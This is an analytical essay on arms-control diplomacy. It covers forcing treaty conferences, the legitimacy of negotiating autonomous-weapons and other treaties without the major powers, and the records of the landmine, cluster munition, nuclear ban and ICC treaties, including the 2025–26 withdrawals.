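States have tried before to use a treaty's own clauses to force a conference on unwilling powers. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allows them underground. One-third of its parties can demand a conference on an amendment. In 1988 Indonesia, Mexico, Peru, Sri Lanka, Venezuela and Yugoslavia proposed to extend the ban to all tests, and they gathered enough support from other parties to require a conference.

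The United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union were the treaty's depositaries, so the first two had to help convene a conference that they did not want. It met in New York for two weeks in January 1991. An amendment needed the approval of a majority of the parties, including all three depositaries. The United States and the United Kingdom opposed the proposed amendment, so it could not pass, and the conference never voted on it. The delegates instead voted 74 to 2, with 19 abstentions, to ask the conference's president to continue consultations. States began negotiating a comprehensive test ban at the Conference on Disarmament in 1994, after American policy changed.

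A minority had been able to start the test ban conference because the major powers kept control over its result. The CCW instead requires a majority to convene a conference, but it does not name any state whose approval is essential. There is also less reason to read a veto into the CCW, because a protocol binds only the governments that accept it, and a state does not need a veto to avoid obligations it does not want. An amendment to the test ban treaty would have bound every party once enough of them had ratified it, including parties that had voted against it.

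The practical lesson for supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons is to settle the adoption rule before asking for a conference. The test ban sponsors knew about the veto but went ahead, mainly to pressure the nuclear powers. Governments that want a finished protocol would need a clear legal position on Article 8 and enough states prepared to defend it on the first day of the conference.

### Why supporters have held back

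Until November 2026, many governments were waiting for the expert group to finish. Bruun and colleagues observed that the group's three-year mandate had made states cautious in other forums. At the New York consultations, most of them still called the CCW the most suitable forum for the subject, at least for now.

Majorities had good reasons to wait. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW, and a treaty that changed how these states designed and used their weapons would achieve more than one written without them. The expert group has also brought some reluctant governments closer to the majority. Britain had thought existing law was sufficient, but it joined the consensus on the new mandate and accepted that the experts would consider a binding protocol, according to UA.News' *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*.

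A 1995 CCW protocol banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness before armies came to depend on them, and the United States, Russia and China all joined it. Autonomous weapons are much harder to ban. Few generals thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has called drones the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation. Most drones still have human operators, but armies have a strong incentive to automate them because jamming can cut the link to the operator.

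Alliances matter too. In 2025, 42 states declared themselves ready to negotiate, including 17 NATO members, among them France, Germany and Italy. Their statement called for an instrument within the CCW but did not insist on binding rules. Of the seven states that proposed negotiations in November 2026, only Belgium belongs to NATO. This suggests that many American allies will support a treaty process that includes the United States but are reluctant to sponsor one that might go ahead without it. They also have to plan joint operations with American forces, the same concern that led to Article 21 of the cluster munitions treaty.

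Cost is a less important reason. The nuclear ban talks were cheap and all UN members shared the bill, so cost is not a serious obstacle to negotiating through the General Assembly. Several states that want a treaty could afford to host stand-alone talks, but the host would also have to face American and Russian displeasure.

Canada and Norway once volunteered for that role, but no government has done so for autonomous weapons. Austria is the obvious candidate because it has led the resolutions on these weapons, but Kmentt presented work in the Assembly as an addition to the CCW. After the November conference, Rauf told Deen that the committed states were increasingly prepared to go elsewhere, though he thought they would first see what the CCW produced in 2027 and 2028.

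That would give the opponents two more years, and they would give up little in return. The previous mandate discouraged action elsewhere for three years, and the new one can do the same whether or not the experts make progress. Meanwhile, the weapons are spreading. Activists say that armies have used drones that choose their own targets, though so far only in a few cases. A ban would be harder to negotiate once many armies relied on such weapons.

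Supporters could take part in the CCW's expert group and, without waiting until 2028, ask the General Assembly to schedule a conference for early 2029. The conference would be cancelled if the CCW had adopted a binding protocol by then. The sponsors of the Arms Trade Treaty used a similar safeguard in 2013, when they negotiated by consensus but kept the subject on the Assembly's agenda. American allies might find it easier to vote for a conference that would take place only if the CCW failed, and Russia would know that blocking the expert group would no longer be enough to stop a treaty.

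## Is it legitimate to proceed over the objections of major powers?

International law would not stop supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty from asking the General Assembly for a conference or holding one themselves. Opponents of such a process therefore usually call it illegitimate rather than illegal, and illegitimacy is harder to prove or refute.

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. A treaty that the United States, Russia and China all reject will not be widely seen as legitimate, whatever its merits, but this doesn't settle whether the other governments wronged anyone by negotiating it.

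Their defenders can argue from four premises:

1. States are legally equal, so none has a special right to decide which treaties the others may negotiate.
2. A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, so objectors keep their legal rights.
3. If one state can block a subject forever, a minority rules the majority.
4. States that a danger affects deserve a voice in the rules about it.

If these premises are right, a majority may legitimately go ahead without the major powers. Each premise is partly right, but the conclusion depends mostly on the one about consent.

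### Equal states with unequal populations

The UN Charter bases the organisation on the "sovereign equality" of its members, so Austria has the same legal capacity to conclude treaties as the United States. But legal equality doesn't require equal votes, and governments have often agreed to unequal ones. The Security Council's five permanent members have vetoes. *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking* (Helfer, 2007) reports that some amendments at the International Monetary Fund need the support of three-fifths of the members, together holding 85 per cent of the voting power, and then bind even those that voted against. The United States has about 16 per cent of the votes, enough to block such an amendment alone.

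Critics of the General Assembly have a point about representation. Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. The 129 least populous members could form a two-thirds majority while representing less than a tenth of humanity.

Giving each state one vote lets Tuvalu cancel out India's vote, but a consensus rule makes this imbalance worse, because it would let Tuvalu stop India. It is also unclear whether critics of equal votes would like votes weighted by population, since China and India together have more than a third of the world's people, whereas Britain and France have less than 2 per cent.

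Weighting votes by capability would suit the major powers better. It would also have practical advantages, since a treaty on nuclear weapons or advanced AI needs their cooperation to achieve its full purpose. But it would be odd if building more of a weapon gave a government the right to more control over the rules on it.

Unequal representation also matters less in treaty talks than in a parliament, because a government that loses the vote can refuse to ratify the treaty. It can fairly complain that it can't easily avoid paying its share of the cost of the talks, but this is a small complaint. The United States owed 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget in 2017, which comes to about $150,000 of the estimated cost of the nuclear ban conference it boycotted.

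### What consent protects

Helfer, a law professor, defines nonconsensual lawmaking as binding a member of a treaty or organisation to an obligation it has not accepted. He leaves out the effects of treaties on non-parties. By this definition, a treaty that a majority adopts and then opens for ratification is ordinary, consensual law.

His main example of nonconsensual lawmaking is much more drastic. Less than three weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Security Council ordered all 191 UN members to criminalise the financing of terrorism and freeze terrorists' assets. It took the core rules from a convention that only four states had ratified. All fifteen Council members voted for the order, including the United States, Britain and France.

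They could reply that every government accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN. Helfer thinks this reply overlooks how states behave, because a government may still be tempted to break a new obligation it finds burdensome, even if it once agreed to the procedure. Either way, states that have imposed duties on others through the Council are in a weak position to complain that a treaty is being imposed on them when they can decline to join it.

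Requiring consent can block changes that would benefit states overall. *Against Consent* (Guzman 2012) gives the example of a country whose factories pollute its neighbour. Suppose pollution controls would cost the polluter 10, and cleaner air is worth 4 to the polluter and 12 to the neighbour. Together they would gain 6, but the polluter alone would lose 6, so it refuses. In economics, a Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, while a Kaldor-Hicks improvement is one in which the winners gain more than the losers lose. A consent rule allows only Pareto improvements unless the winners compensate the losers. Here the neighbour could pay the polluter 7 and both would benefit. Guzman worries that such bargains get much harder to strike as the number of states grows, so the status quo survives even when most states would gain from changing it.

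This doesn't quite work as an argument for treaties without the major powers, because a majority vote removes the polluter's power to prevent negotiations but the polluter can still stay out of the treaty and go on polluting. Guzman instead proposes that states give more weight to non-binding norms from international courts and organisations.

Helfer describes the same difficulty as a trade-off between two deficits. When states can choose whether to join a treaty, too few of the important ones do. This is the participation deficit, and his example is the Kyoto Protocol, which could not do much about climate change without the main emitters. Imposing a rule on states without their consent may lead more of them to break it, which worsens the compliance deficit. Going ahead with a treaty without the major powers respects their consent but does not in itself reduce the participation deficit.

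Consent also does not protect states from treaties that other states make among themselves. Guzman's example is OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries. Its members agreed to its practices, but most of the countries they harm were never asked. Weapons treaties can likewise deprive non-parties of an ally's help or damage their reputation, and other treaties can affect their trade.

Non-parties have little reason to complain about some of these effects. A government that refuses to let an ally store banned mines on its soil is deciding what happens on its own territory, and the ally never had a right to store them there. Stigma is mostly criticism, and no state has a right to be free of that. Under the shipping framework, however, ports would have charged ships whose own governments had rejected the rules. This gave the United States a much stronger complaint than it had about the nuclear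 ban, though it also had a seat at the shipping talks, where it could raise that complaint.

### A voice or a veto?

Buchanan and Keohane reject the view that a global institution is legitimate only if all states consent to it, because this would give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". They accept that requiring universal consent might protect weak states from strong ones, but they doubt that weak states need this protection, since they are the majority in multilateral institutions and usually have more to fear from what powerful states do outside them. Guzman adds that few people would think a national parliament legitimate if it could pass laws only unanimously.

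The comparison with a parliament is limited because governments that cannot start treaty negotiations in one forum can start them in another, while legislators have no other parliament to try. Russia can block negotiations in the CCW, but it cannot stop Austria from inviting other governments to negotiate in Vienna. A veto in a single forum therefore does not amount to minority rule, as long as the majority is free to negotiate elsewhere.

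States blocked by a veto in a consensus forum are free to negotiate elsewhere, which weakens the case against such forums. It also weakens the case against leaving them, because opponents of leaving who defend the veto as harmless for this reason can hardly call it illegitimate when states do negotiate elsewhere.

Blocking a treaty may not preserve equality among states either. In *The Decay of Consent*, Krisch (2014) examined whether lawmaking on competition, climate change and terrorism financing was moving away from consent. He found that international law had kept much of its consensual character, but that states were increasingly bypassing it through informal and unilateral measures, which often placed some states clearly above others. In competition law, for instance, the United States and the European Union apply their own rules to foreign companies whose conduct affects their markets,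 and small countries have no vote on those rules.

This finding supports formal treaty talks, where weaker states at least have a say, but it doesn't show that majorities should always prevail. Krisch has some sympathy for the argument that international law needs less consent, but considers it one-sided because it neglects the question of who should decide what. An outvoted major power might also respond by doing more of its business in small, informal groups.

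The premise about affected states also has a limit. *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* (2016), an essay on the philosopher Tom Christiano, endorses his view that people do not acquire a right to global democracy merely because decisions abroad affect them. It argues that countries are not yet interdependent enough for justice to require a common legal order with wide powers over them. Governments that want a voice in treaty talks are asking for much less, since such talks leave each state free to stay out.

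The major powers are affected states too, and a treaty on their own weapons affects them more than most. If being affected entitles a state to be heard, sponsors owe the major powers an invitation and a serious hearing but do not need their agreement. Governments also do not always represent their people. Many UN members are not democracies, and support from most governments can be quite different from support from most of the people they govern.

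### The nuclear powers' own case

On 7 July 2017, the day the conference adopted the nuclear ban treaty, the United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement that they did "not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to" it (quoted in JURIST, *UN adopts historic nuclear disarmament treaty*, 2017). They said the treaty disregarded "the realities of the international security environment" and was incompatible with nuclear deterrence, which in their view had been essential to peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years.

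London CND's *UK refuses to ‘sign, ratify or ever become party to’ nuclear ban* quotes another passage, in which the three governments said there would be "no change in the legal obligations on our countries". They also rejected any claim that the treaty contributed to customary international law, the only way it might eventually have bound them without their signing it.

The three governments relied on the same rule of consent as the treaty's defenders, and objected that the treaty was a mistake, not that the majority had no right to negotiate it. Sanders-Zakre (2017), in *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted*, reported that the nuclear-armed states and their allies called the treaty irrelevant and potentially even dangerous. Both could be true. The treaty cannot remove a warhead without its owner's cooperation, but it could encourage voters in Germany or the Netherlands to demand that American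 nuclear weapons leave their country. Russia and North Korea would face far less of this pressure. If deterrence keeps the peace, a ban that weakens only the democracies could make war more likely.

The sponsors answered that the nuclear powers should not decide alone whether to take the risk. In the treaty's preamble, they pointed out that the effects of nuclear weapons cross borders and that nobody could deal with them adequately. Ploughshares Fund (2017), an American foundation that supported the treaty, made a similar argument about countries that have no nuclear weapons but would suffer immensely from their use. The preamble also refers to the duty to negotiate on disarmament in good faith, which the United States, Britain and France had accepted in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

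Campaigners also pointed to how many states supported the treaty. In Article 36's *Majority of states agree to ban nuclear weapons at United Nations* (2017), Richard Moyes said that the negotiating states represented a majority of the world's countries. He was right, since the 122 states that voted for the treaty were 63 per cent of the UN's membership. However, a count of countries cannot show whether deterrence works.

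The disagreement about deterrence will probably continue, because nobody can test how the last 70 years would have gone without nuclear weapons. This disagreement gives the nuclear powers a reason to stay out of the ban and argue against it publicly, but not a right to stop other governments from renouncing the weapons, particularly when those governments would also suffer if deterrence failed.

The nuclear powers have a stronger argument when they say that a treaty written without them cannot work as a disarmament plan. The sponsors partly accepted this, so they sought only a prohibition. They also left some technical matters open. Under Article 4, a nuclear-armed state can join first and then agree a timetable for destroying its weapons, and an international authority, not yet chosen, would verify the work. That seems a sensible way to write rules for absent states, though none of them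 has used it.

### Competing treaties and selective entry

A new treaty can also divide the law, since some states will follow the old rules and others the new ones. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* deals with the simplest conflicts. If two states belong to both treaties, the later one normally prevails between them where the two are incompatible. If only one of them has joined the new treaty, the old one still governs their relations. These rules don't solve practical problems such as duplicate meetings and reports, which are hardest on small foreign ministries.

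Political scientists use the term "contested multilateralism" for attempts to challenge one institution by moving to another or creating a new one. *Contested multilateralism as credible signaling* argues that creating a rival forum can work partly because it reduces the benefits of cooperation in the short run. Governments that accept this loss show that they are serious, and the defenders of the old forum may then compromise. The article's case studies, including one on development banks, make the theory plausible but don't show how often it works.

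The damage to the old forum may depend on why states leave. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl (2016), in *Varieties of contested multilateralism*, expect larger effects on an institution's constitutional quality when states reject its political order than when they dislike a particular policy. A coalition that left the CCW over one weapon but kept working there on others would probably do it little harm. If the same governments decided consensus forums were useless and took every subject elsewhere, the CCW might not recover.

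A further objection to stand-alone processes is that the declarations states must endorse to join settle in advance whether there will be a ban. The definitions and exceptions remain open, and states that want to write rules for themselves can reasonably exclude those that oppose having any. But a two-thirds majority in a self-selected group is weak evidence of what other states think, and the sponsors should not present it as the world's opinion.

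### Russia can use the same argument

The argument for starting negotiations by majority vote applies whoever the majority is and whatever it wants. Russia used the General Assembly to start negotiations on the cybercrime convention over Western objections, and human rights groups opposed the project. Someone who welcomed the nuclear mandate cannot condemn the cybercrime one simply because powerful states voted against it.

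Critics of the cybercrime negotiations can still object on procedural grounds that the UN's expert group on cybercrime had not finished its work, and that the 79 votes in favour came from 41 per cent of UN members, compared with 59 per cent for the nuclear mandate. A defender of majority launches could require support from at least half the membership, but would have to apply that minimum to negotiations they favour as well. The objection about low support also lost much of its force once the Assembly adopted the finished convention without a vote, since the nuclear ban never had such broad agreement.

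Counting democracies doesn't cleanly separate the cybercrime mandate from the nuclear one either. Buchanan and Keohane presume that an institution is illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights, though a few may stay out. Western democracies mostly opposed the cybercrime mandate, but India supported it, and the United States and most of its NATO allies had opposed the nuclear mandate. Supporters of the nuclear ban who used this standard against Russia's cybercrime mandate would have to explain why it didn't also count against the ban. Their best answer would be that many democracies, including Austria, Ireland and Mexico, wanted the ban, which weakens the presumption but doesn't remove it.

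The rights groups had a better objection. They feared that governments would use the text's rules on sharing electronic evidence against critics. States' freedom to choose whether to ratify doesn't answer this objection, because it doesn't protect critics from their own government.

### Questions to ask of a proposed process

Buchanan and Keohane judge a global institution's legitimacy by whether it avoids persistently violating the least controversial human rights, provides benefits that a feasible alternative would not, and lives up to its own procedures and goals. They weigh these criteria together, so an institution can be weak on one and still have a good claim to support. They also want outsiders to have enough information to judge the institution and challenge its terms.

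They designed their tests with permanent bodies such as the World Trade Organization in mind. A conference that only drafts a treaty for states that choose to join doesn't need to meet such a high standard, but the tests adapt well to treaty launches. The table applies them to three cases and adds questions drawn from the arguments about consent and voice.

| Question | Landmine ban | Nuclear ban | Cybercrime convention |
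|---|---|---|---|
| Did sponsors give the existing forum a fair chance? | Yes, at the CCW review of 1995–96 | Yes, after two decades of deadlock | Only partly, because the expert group was still working |
| Could every affected state take part? | Yes, but only those that endorsed the aim could vote | Yes, though the nuclear-armed states declined | Yes, and the main opponents did |
| Who might bear costs without consenting? | Non-parties that lose allies' help with mines | People under a nuclear umbrella, if the ban weakens deterrence | People whose data governments share |
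| Does the text threaten basic rights? | No | No | Critics say so, despite its human rights article |
| Could outsiders follow and challenge the drafting? | Yes, campaigners had wide access | Mostly, but not in the closed final meetings | In formal sessions |
| Is it useful without the absent powers? | Yes, many members had mines to destroy | As a prohibition, but not as a disarmament plan | Yes, for cooperation among its parties |

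Some of these questions matter more than others. If a treaty binds only its members and places little burden on outsiders, sponsors can reasonably proceed after a modest effort to include everyone. They need a much stronger case if the treaty would charge non-parties' ships, restrict their trade or give police new powers over people who had no say. A serious threat to basic rights should count against any treaty, even one that every government supports.

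Sponsors should also ask whether they would accept the same procedure from a rival. Governments that want a treaty on AI may later face a majority that wants a different one, perhaps with wide powers to monitor how people use AI systems. If they would then insist on a two-thirds vote, open drafting or more time in the existing forum, they should first write those protections into their own mandate.

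## Do treaties without the major powers change behaviour?

Governments that negotiate a treaty over a major power's objections usually hope to change that power's behaviour as well as their own. Whether they succeed depends partly on whether we measure membership, members' compliance, changes in non-parties' behaviour, or reductions in the harm that led states to negotiate. These outcomes don't always improve together. In December 2025 the landmine ban had 166 parties, more than ever before, yet mines and leftover explosives killed or injured more people that year than in any year since 2020.

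High compliance can also overstate a treaty's effect. Suppose 100 governments join a ban on a weapon and 95 obey it, but 90 of those had already given the weapon up. The compliance rate is 95 per cent, but the treaty changed the behaviour of at most five governments. The states that join a treaty may be the ones that would have complied anyway, which political scientists call the selection problem. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that high compliance often just means that a treaty requires little.

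Researchers have tried to separate a treaty's effect from the kind of government that joins it by studying an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting payments for imports. Governments that accepted the rule restricted payments less. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, attributed most of the difference to the kind of government that accepts such a rule. Simmons and Hopkins (2005) compared governments that were alike in other respects and still found that the rule had an effect. Such comparisons are harder to make for weapons treaties, because few states face the same threats, and those that do often make the same choice about joining.

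### What the parties to the landmine ban gave up

The landmine ban now has 162 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), and 157 of them report having no stockpile. Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, a total of more than 55 million mines. The figures come from the annual report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which Human Rights Watch helped found. Both organisations want the treaty to succeed but also document its failures in detail.

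More than sixty parties to the Mine Ban Treaty had no stockpile to destroy when they joined, and some of the others would probably have scrapped ageing mines anyway. Finland and Poland are better evidence that the treaty mattered. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining in 2012. Poland had a similar number and destroyed most of them after signing the treaty but before ratifying it in December 2012. Both countries had to leave the treaty before they could acquire mines again.

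Parties have been slower to meet some other duties. Greece should have destroyed its stockpile by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010, and neither has finished. Thirty-two parties have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia in March 2026. But according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025*, 26 of the 32 parties that still had clearance deadlines in 2025 had been at work for 20 years or more, although the treaty originally gave them ten.

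The treaty has no permanent inspection body, so outsiders depend on governments' own reports and on what campaigners can find. In April 2025 Ukraine reported that it did not produce antipersonnel mines. Meanwhile, Ukrainian groups were raising money on social media for parts to make 10,000 of them with 3D printers.

Parties can also ask one another for explanations through the UN Secretary-General. Thailand did this in July 2025, after mines injured several of its soldiers on the Cambodian border. It accused Cambodia of having recently laid them. Cambodia said the mines were left over from earlier wars. A British mine expert who examined photographs thought they had been in the ground for a few months at most. Cambodia sent a formal reply in October, but the two governments still disagreed about what had happened.

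### Production, trade and use outside the treaty

More than 50 states have made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 have stopped. Most of those that stopped joined the treaty, but the International Campaign to Ban Landmines also lists four non-parties: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. In 2025 it counted 12 non-parties that made mines or had not ruled out making them. By November 2026 the number was 15, partly because some European states had left the treaty. Five of the 15 seem to be producing or developing mines: India, Myanmar, Poland, Russia and South Korea.

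It is hard to tell whether a treaty caused a non-party's restraint. The United States, which has not joined the Mine Ban Treaty, stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, five years before the treaty existed. The treaty cannot explain why this moratorium began, but it may help explain why the moratorium lasted 32 years.

Later US policy varied with the president. The campaign took the United States off its list of producers in 2014, under Barack Obama, and put it back in 2020 after Donald Trump lifted the ban on production. In June 2022 Joe Biden restored the ban and promised not to export mines or use them outside the Korean peninsula. He broke that policy in November and December 2024 by sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine. In 2025 the second Trump administration reversed earlier limits on using mines, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest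 Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

The same article quotes the campaign's finding that American forces may have scattered antivehicle mines from the air in or near populated parts of Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not ban antivehicle mines, but the system in question, Gator, was designed to scatter antipersonnel mines along with them. Such mixed packages were among the weapons the United States tried to protect in the 1997 negotiations.

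The heaviest users of antipersonnel mines have not stopped laying them. Myanmar's army has laid them every year since the campaign to ban them began reporting in 1999. Russia has used at least 13 types in Ukraine since 2022, including some it made as recently as 2021. Iran and North Korea have also laid mines in the past two years.

The landmine ban looks more successful when judged by votes at the UN. Support for the General Assembly's yearly resolution on the ban grew from 142 votes in 1997 to 173 in 2024, when only Russia voted against. But voting for the resolution commits a government to very little. Singapore voted in favour in 2024 while saying that a blanket ban "may be counterproductive". Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland also regularly voted for the resolution before they left the treaty.

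### Why casualties are a poor measure of the treaty

Mines and leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 per cent more than in 2024. *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет*, an article on the Russian news site The Insider, gives earlier totals of 7,093 in 2020, about 5,500 in 2021 and 4,700 in 2022. The number has risen since 2022. Civilians made up 84 per cent of the casualties in 2025, and half of the civilians whose ages were known were children.

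Just over half of the casualties were in Myanmar (1,891) and Syria (1,602), neither of which has joined the treaty. In Myanmar, both the army and the militias fighting it widely use mines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Syria's total rose by more than 50 per cent because people were returning home after the fall of the Assad government, and many of them walked into old minefields. The increase is therefore weak evidence of whether governments had become more willing to lay mines.

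The totals also include casualties from weapons that the treaty doesn't cover, or that no government laid. Of the 6,279 casualties in 2024, mines improvised by armed groups caused 2,077 and factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540. The rest came from other devices, such as antivehicle mines and unexploded shells. The figure for factory-made mines is the most relevant to a treaty between governments, and it tripled between 2020 and 2024, reaching its highest level since 2011.

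The treaty has probably prevented many injuries, but nobody can estimate with much confidence how many people the 55 million destroyed mines would have hurt. Armies would never have laid some of them, and others would have stayed in the ground for decades.

Casualties also depend on money for clearance, some of which comes from non-parties. The United States was one of the three largest donors in 2024, so it did more than many parties to reduce the harm from mines. Its later freeze on foreign aid disrupted clearance programmes around the world, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). Contributions to the UN's fund for mine action fell from $125 million to $46 million in the seven years to 2025, according to Arab News' *At least 58 states, territories contaminated by mines*.

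### The five withdrawals

In March 2025, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended withdrawing from the landmine ban, which no state had ever left. They said that security in their region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown. They wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed in April. Its prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but needed to prepare for changes in its security environment.

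| State | Left the treaty | Plans for antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 December 2025 | Acquire a new stockpile |
| Latvia | 27 December 2025 | Acquire mines, perhaps with EU funds |
| Lithuania | 27 December 2025 | Produce them, possibly with Poland and Ukraine |
| Finland | 10 January 2026 | Start making one million in 2028 |
| Poland | 20 February 2026 | Buy almost 15 million from domestic manufacturers |

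Poland alone has ordered more than a quarter as many mines as all parties together have destroyed. The National reported that Polish officials have also spoken of exporting mines to allies. Five countries have left the treaty, while the Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon have joined, so membership is only two below its 2022 level. That small drop understates the change, because the five that left may soon hold many millions of mines.

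Armed forces in three of the five states had earlier said that they did not need antipersonnel mines. The Finnish Defence Forces wrote in 2022 that they did not consider the mines "a critical and necessary capability". In January 2024 Latvia's commander said that more efficient and modern weapons could have the same or a greater effect. He added that mines did little against mechanised infantry and that watching minefields day and night took many soldiers. Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that there was "currently no need" to withdraw from the treaty, three months before his defence minister recommended it.

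Critics conclude that the governments left for political reasons. Tamar Gabelnick, the campaign's director, said the governments wanted to show voters they were doing something, and asked how mines could stop drones, according to The Insider. Adam Ploszka of Amnesty International said Poland had presented no data showing that antipersonnel mines had held back Russian troops in Ukraine, according to the Polish defence news site Portal Obronny (*Miny przeciwpiechotne zabijają coraz więcej osób. Polska wycofała się z kluczowego traktatu*). He cited military experts who said whole belts of obstacles had held the troops back.

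This criticism is fair but incomplete. Mines are normally part of such belts, so their contribution is hard to isolate. A government that doubts its allies will come quickly may also want a cheap weapon, even if its generals consider it only moderately useful.

The treaty's rules gave these governments a reason to leave early. Withdrawal takes six months and cannot take effect during a war, so a government that fears an invasion in a few years risks being bound by the treaty during that war if it stays.

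The five countries that left the Mine Ban Treaty faced few consequences. At least 22 parties expressed concern, as did the UN Secretary-General, the Red Cross and 101 Nobel laureates, and more than 80,000 Europeans signed a petition. But the International Campaign to Ban Landmines itself called other governments' public reaction "relatively muted". The five stayed in NATO and the European Union, and their allies had little wish to punish countries they might soon have to help defend. The exits also reduced the number of NATO members in the treaty from 31 of 32 to 26, which makes it easier for another ally to leave.

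### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not withdraw because it was already at war, so on 18 July 2025 it told the UN it was suspending the treaty instead. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has since acquired, made and used antipersonnel mines, including types dropped from drones.

Ukraine relies on a general rule that a state may sometimes suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. It says that when it joined the treaty, it was counting on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it. After Russia invaded, Ukraine could no longer count on that promise.

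Campaigners reply that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations, so its drafters clearly had war in mind. It would make little sense for a weapons treaty to lapse when a party is attacked. Campaigners also cite Article 73 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties to argue that the rule on changed circumstances doesn't apply in armed conflict. This argument is weaker, because Article 73 only leaves open the questions that arise when hostilities break out. Even so, the campaigners have the better legal case. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reported that several states sent the UN formal objections.

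Ukraine's moral case for using mines is stronger than its legal one. Russia never joined the treaty and has mined large parts of Ukraine, while Ukraine had promised not to use mines even in its own defence. Any treaty that leaves out a major power may put its parties in this position if that power attacks them. The drafters accepted this risk because they thought mines harmed civilians more than they helped armies.

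### Cluster munitions

The cluster munitions ban has a similar record. By the end of 2023 its parties had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, nearly 1.5 million weapons containing about 179 million submunitions. The United States has not joined the treaty, but the American company Textron stopped making cluster bombs in 2016, saying that the political environment had made it hard to get approval for foreign sales. The treaty had helped to stigmatise the weapons, though Saudi Arabia's use of them in Yemen had also angered many members of Congress.

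The war in Ukraine then undid part of this. Russia and Ukraine, neither of which is a party to the treaty, have both used cluster munitions since 2022. The campaign's researchers counted 1,172 casualties from these weapons worldwide in 2022, the most since their annual reports began in 2010. The United States started sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in July 2023, when ordinary artillery shells were running short. US allies that are parties to the treaty, including Britain and Canada, objected only mildly.

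Lithuania became the first state to leave the cluster munitions ban, on 6 March 2025. It said it needed every means of deterring Russia, and soon gave the same reason for leaving the landmine treaty. Its example may have made it easier for its neighbours to leave the landmine treaty too, since they could see that Lithuania had faced almost no consequences.

### The nuclear ban

Nine years after 122 states voted for the treaty banning nuclear weapons, it has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). None of the parties has nuclear weapons, and nearly all had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire any. Their compliance is therefore almost no evidence of whether the ban changes behaviour.

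The nuclear-armed states have not moved towards disarmament. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reported that they had 12,241 warheads in January 2025 and that some are enlarging their arsenals. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor.

But including the major powers has not guaranteed results either. The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 2026 its review conference failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row, even after negotiators had dropped a call for new talks between the United States and Russia. Critics who fault the nuclear ban for not reducing arsenals should apply the same test to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, at least for the past decade.

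The ban has had more visible effects on investors. In January 2018, six months after states adopted the text, the large Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. Dutch campaigners had been pressing the fund to divest for years, so the treaty was at most one influence. Divestment has little direct effect on arsenals, because governments pay for the weapons and can cover a contractor's higher borrowing costs.

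The treaty briefly seemed to be gaining ground among American allies. Germany and Norway sent observers to its first two meetings of parties, in 2022 and 2023, but not to the third, in March 2025. By then, European governments were more worried about losing American nuclear protection than about criticism for relying on it.

The first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026 and was due to last until 4 December. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reported that Guterres urged the remaining states to ratify. Delegates set out to write an action plan for the next five years. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reported that in the opening days they called for more members, a way of verifying disarmament, and help for victims and polluted land. Parties can do much of the work on victims and land without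 the nuclear powers, but they have no nuclear weapons of their own whose elimination could be verified.

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression. States adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, on 17 July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States, China and Israel voted against it. By 2025 the statute had 125 parties.

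Unlike the weapons bans, the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court can directly affect people from countries that have not joined, because the court may try them for crimes committed in a member country. For that reason, the United States has fought it harder than the weapons bans. In 2002 Congress restricted military aid to many members that would not sign agreements protecting Americans from the court. The United States still found the court useful at times. It let the Security Council refer Darfur to the prosecutor in 2005 and voted to refer Libya in 2011.

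US opposition to the International Criminal Court hardened again after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024. By the end of 2025 the Trump administration had sanctioned eleven of the court's judges and prosecutors. The sanctions freeze any assets they hold in the United States and make it risky for banks and other companies to deal with those officials.

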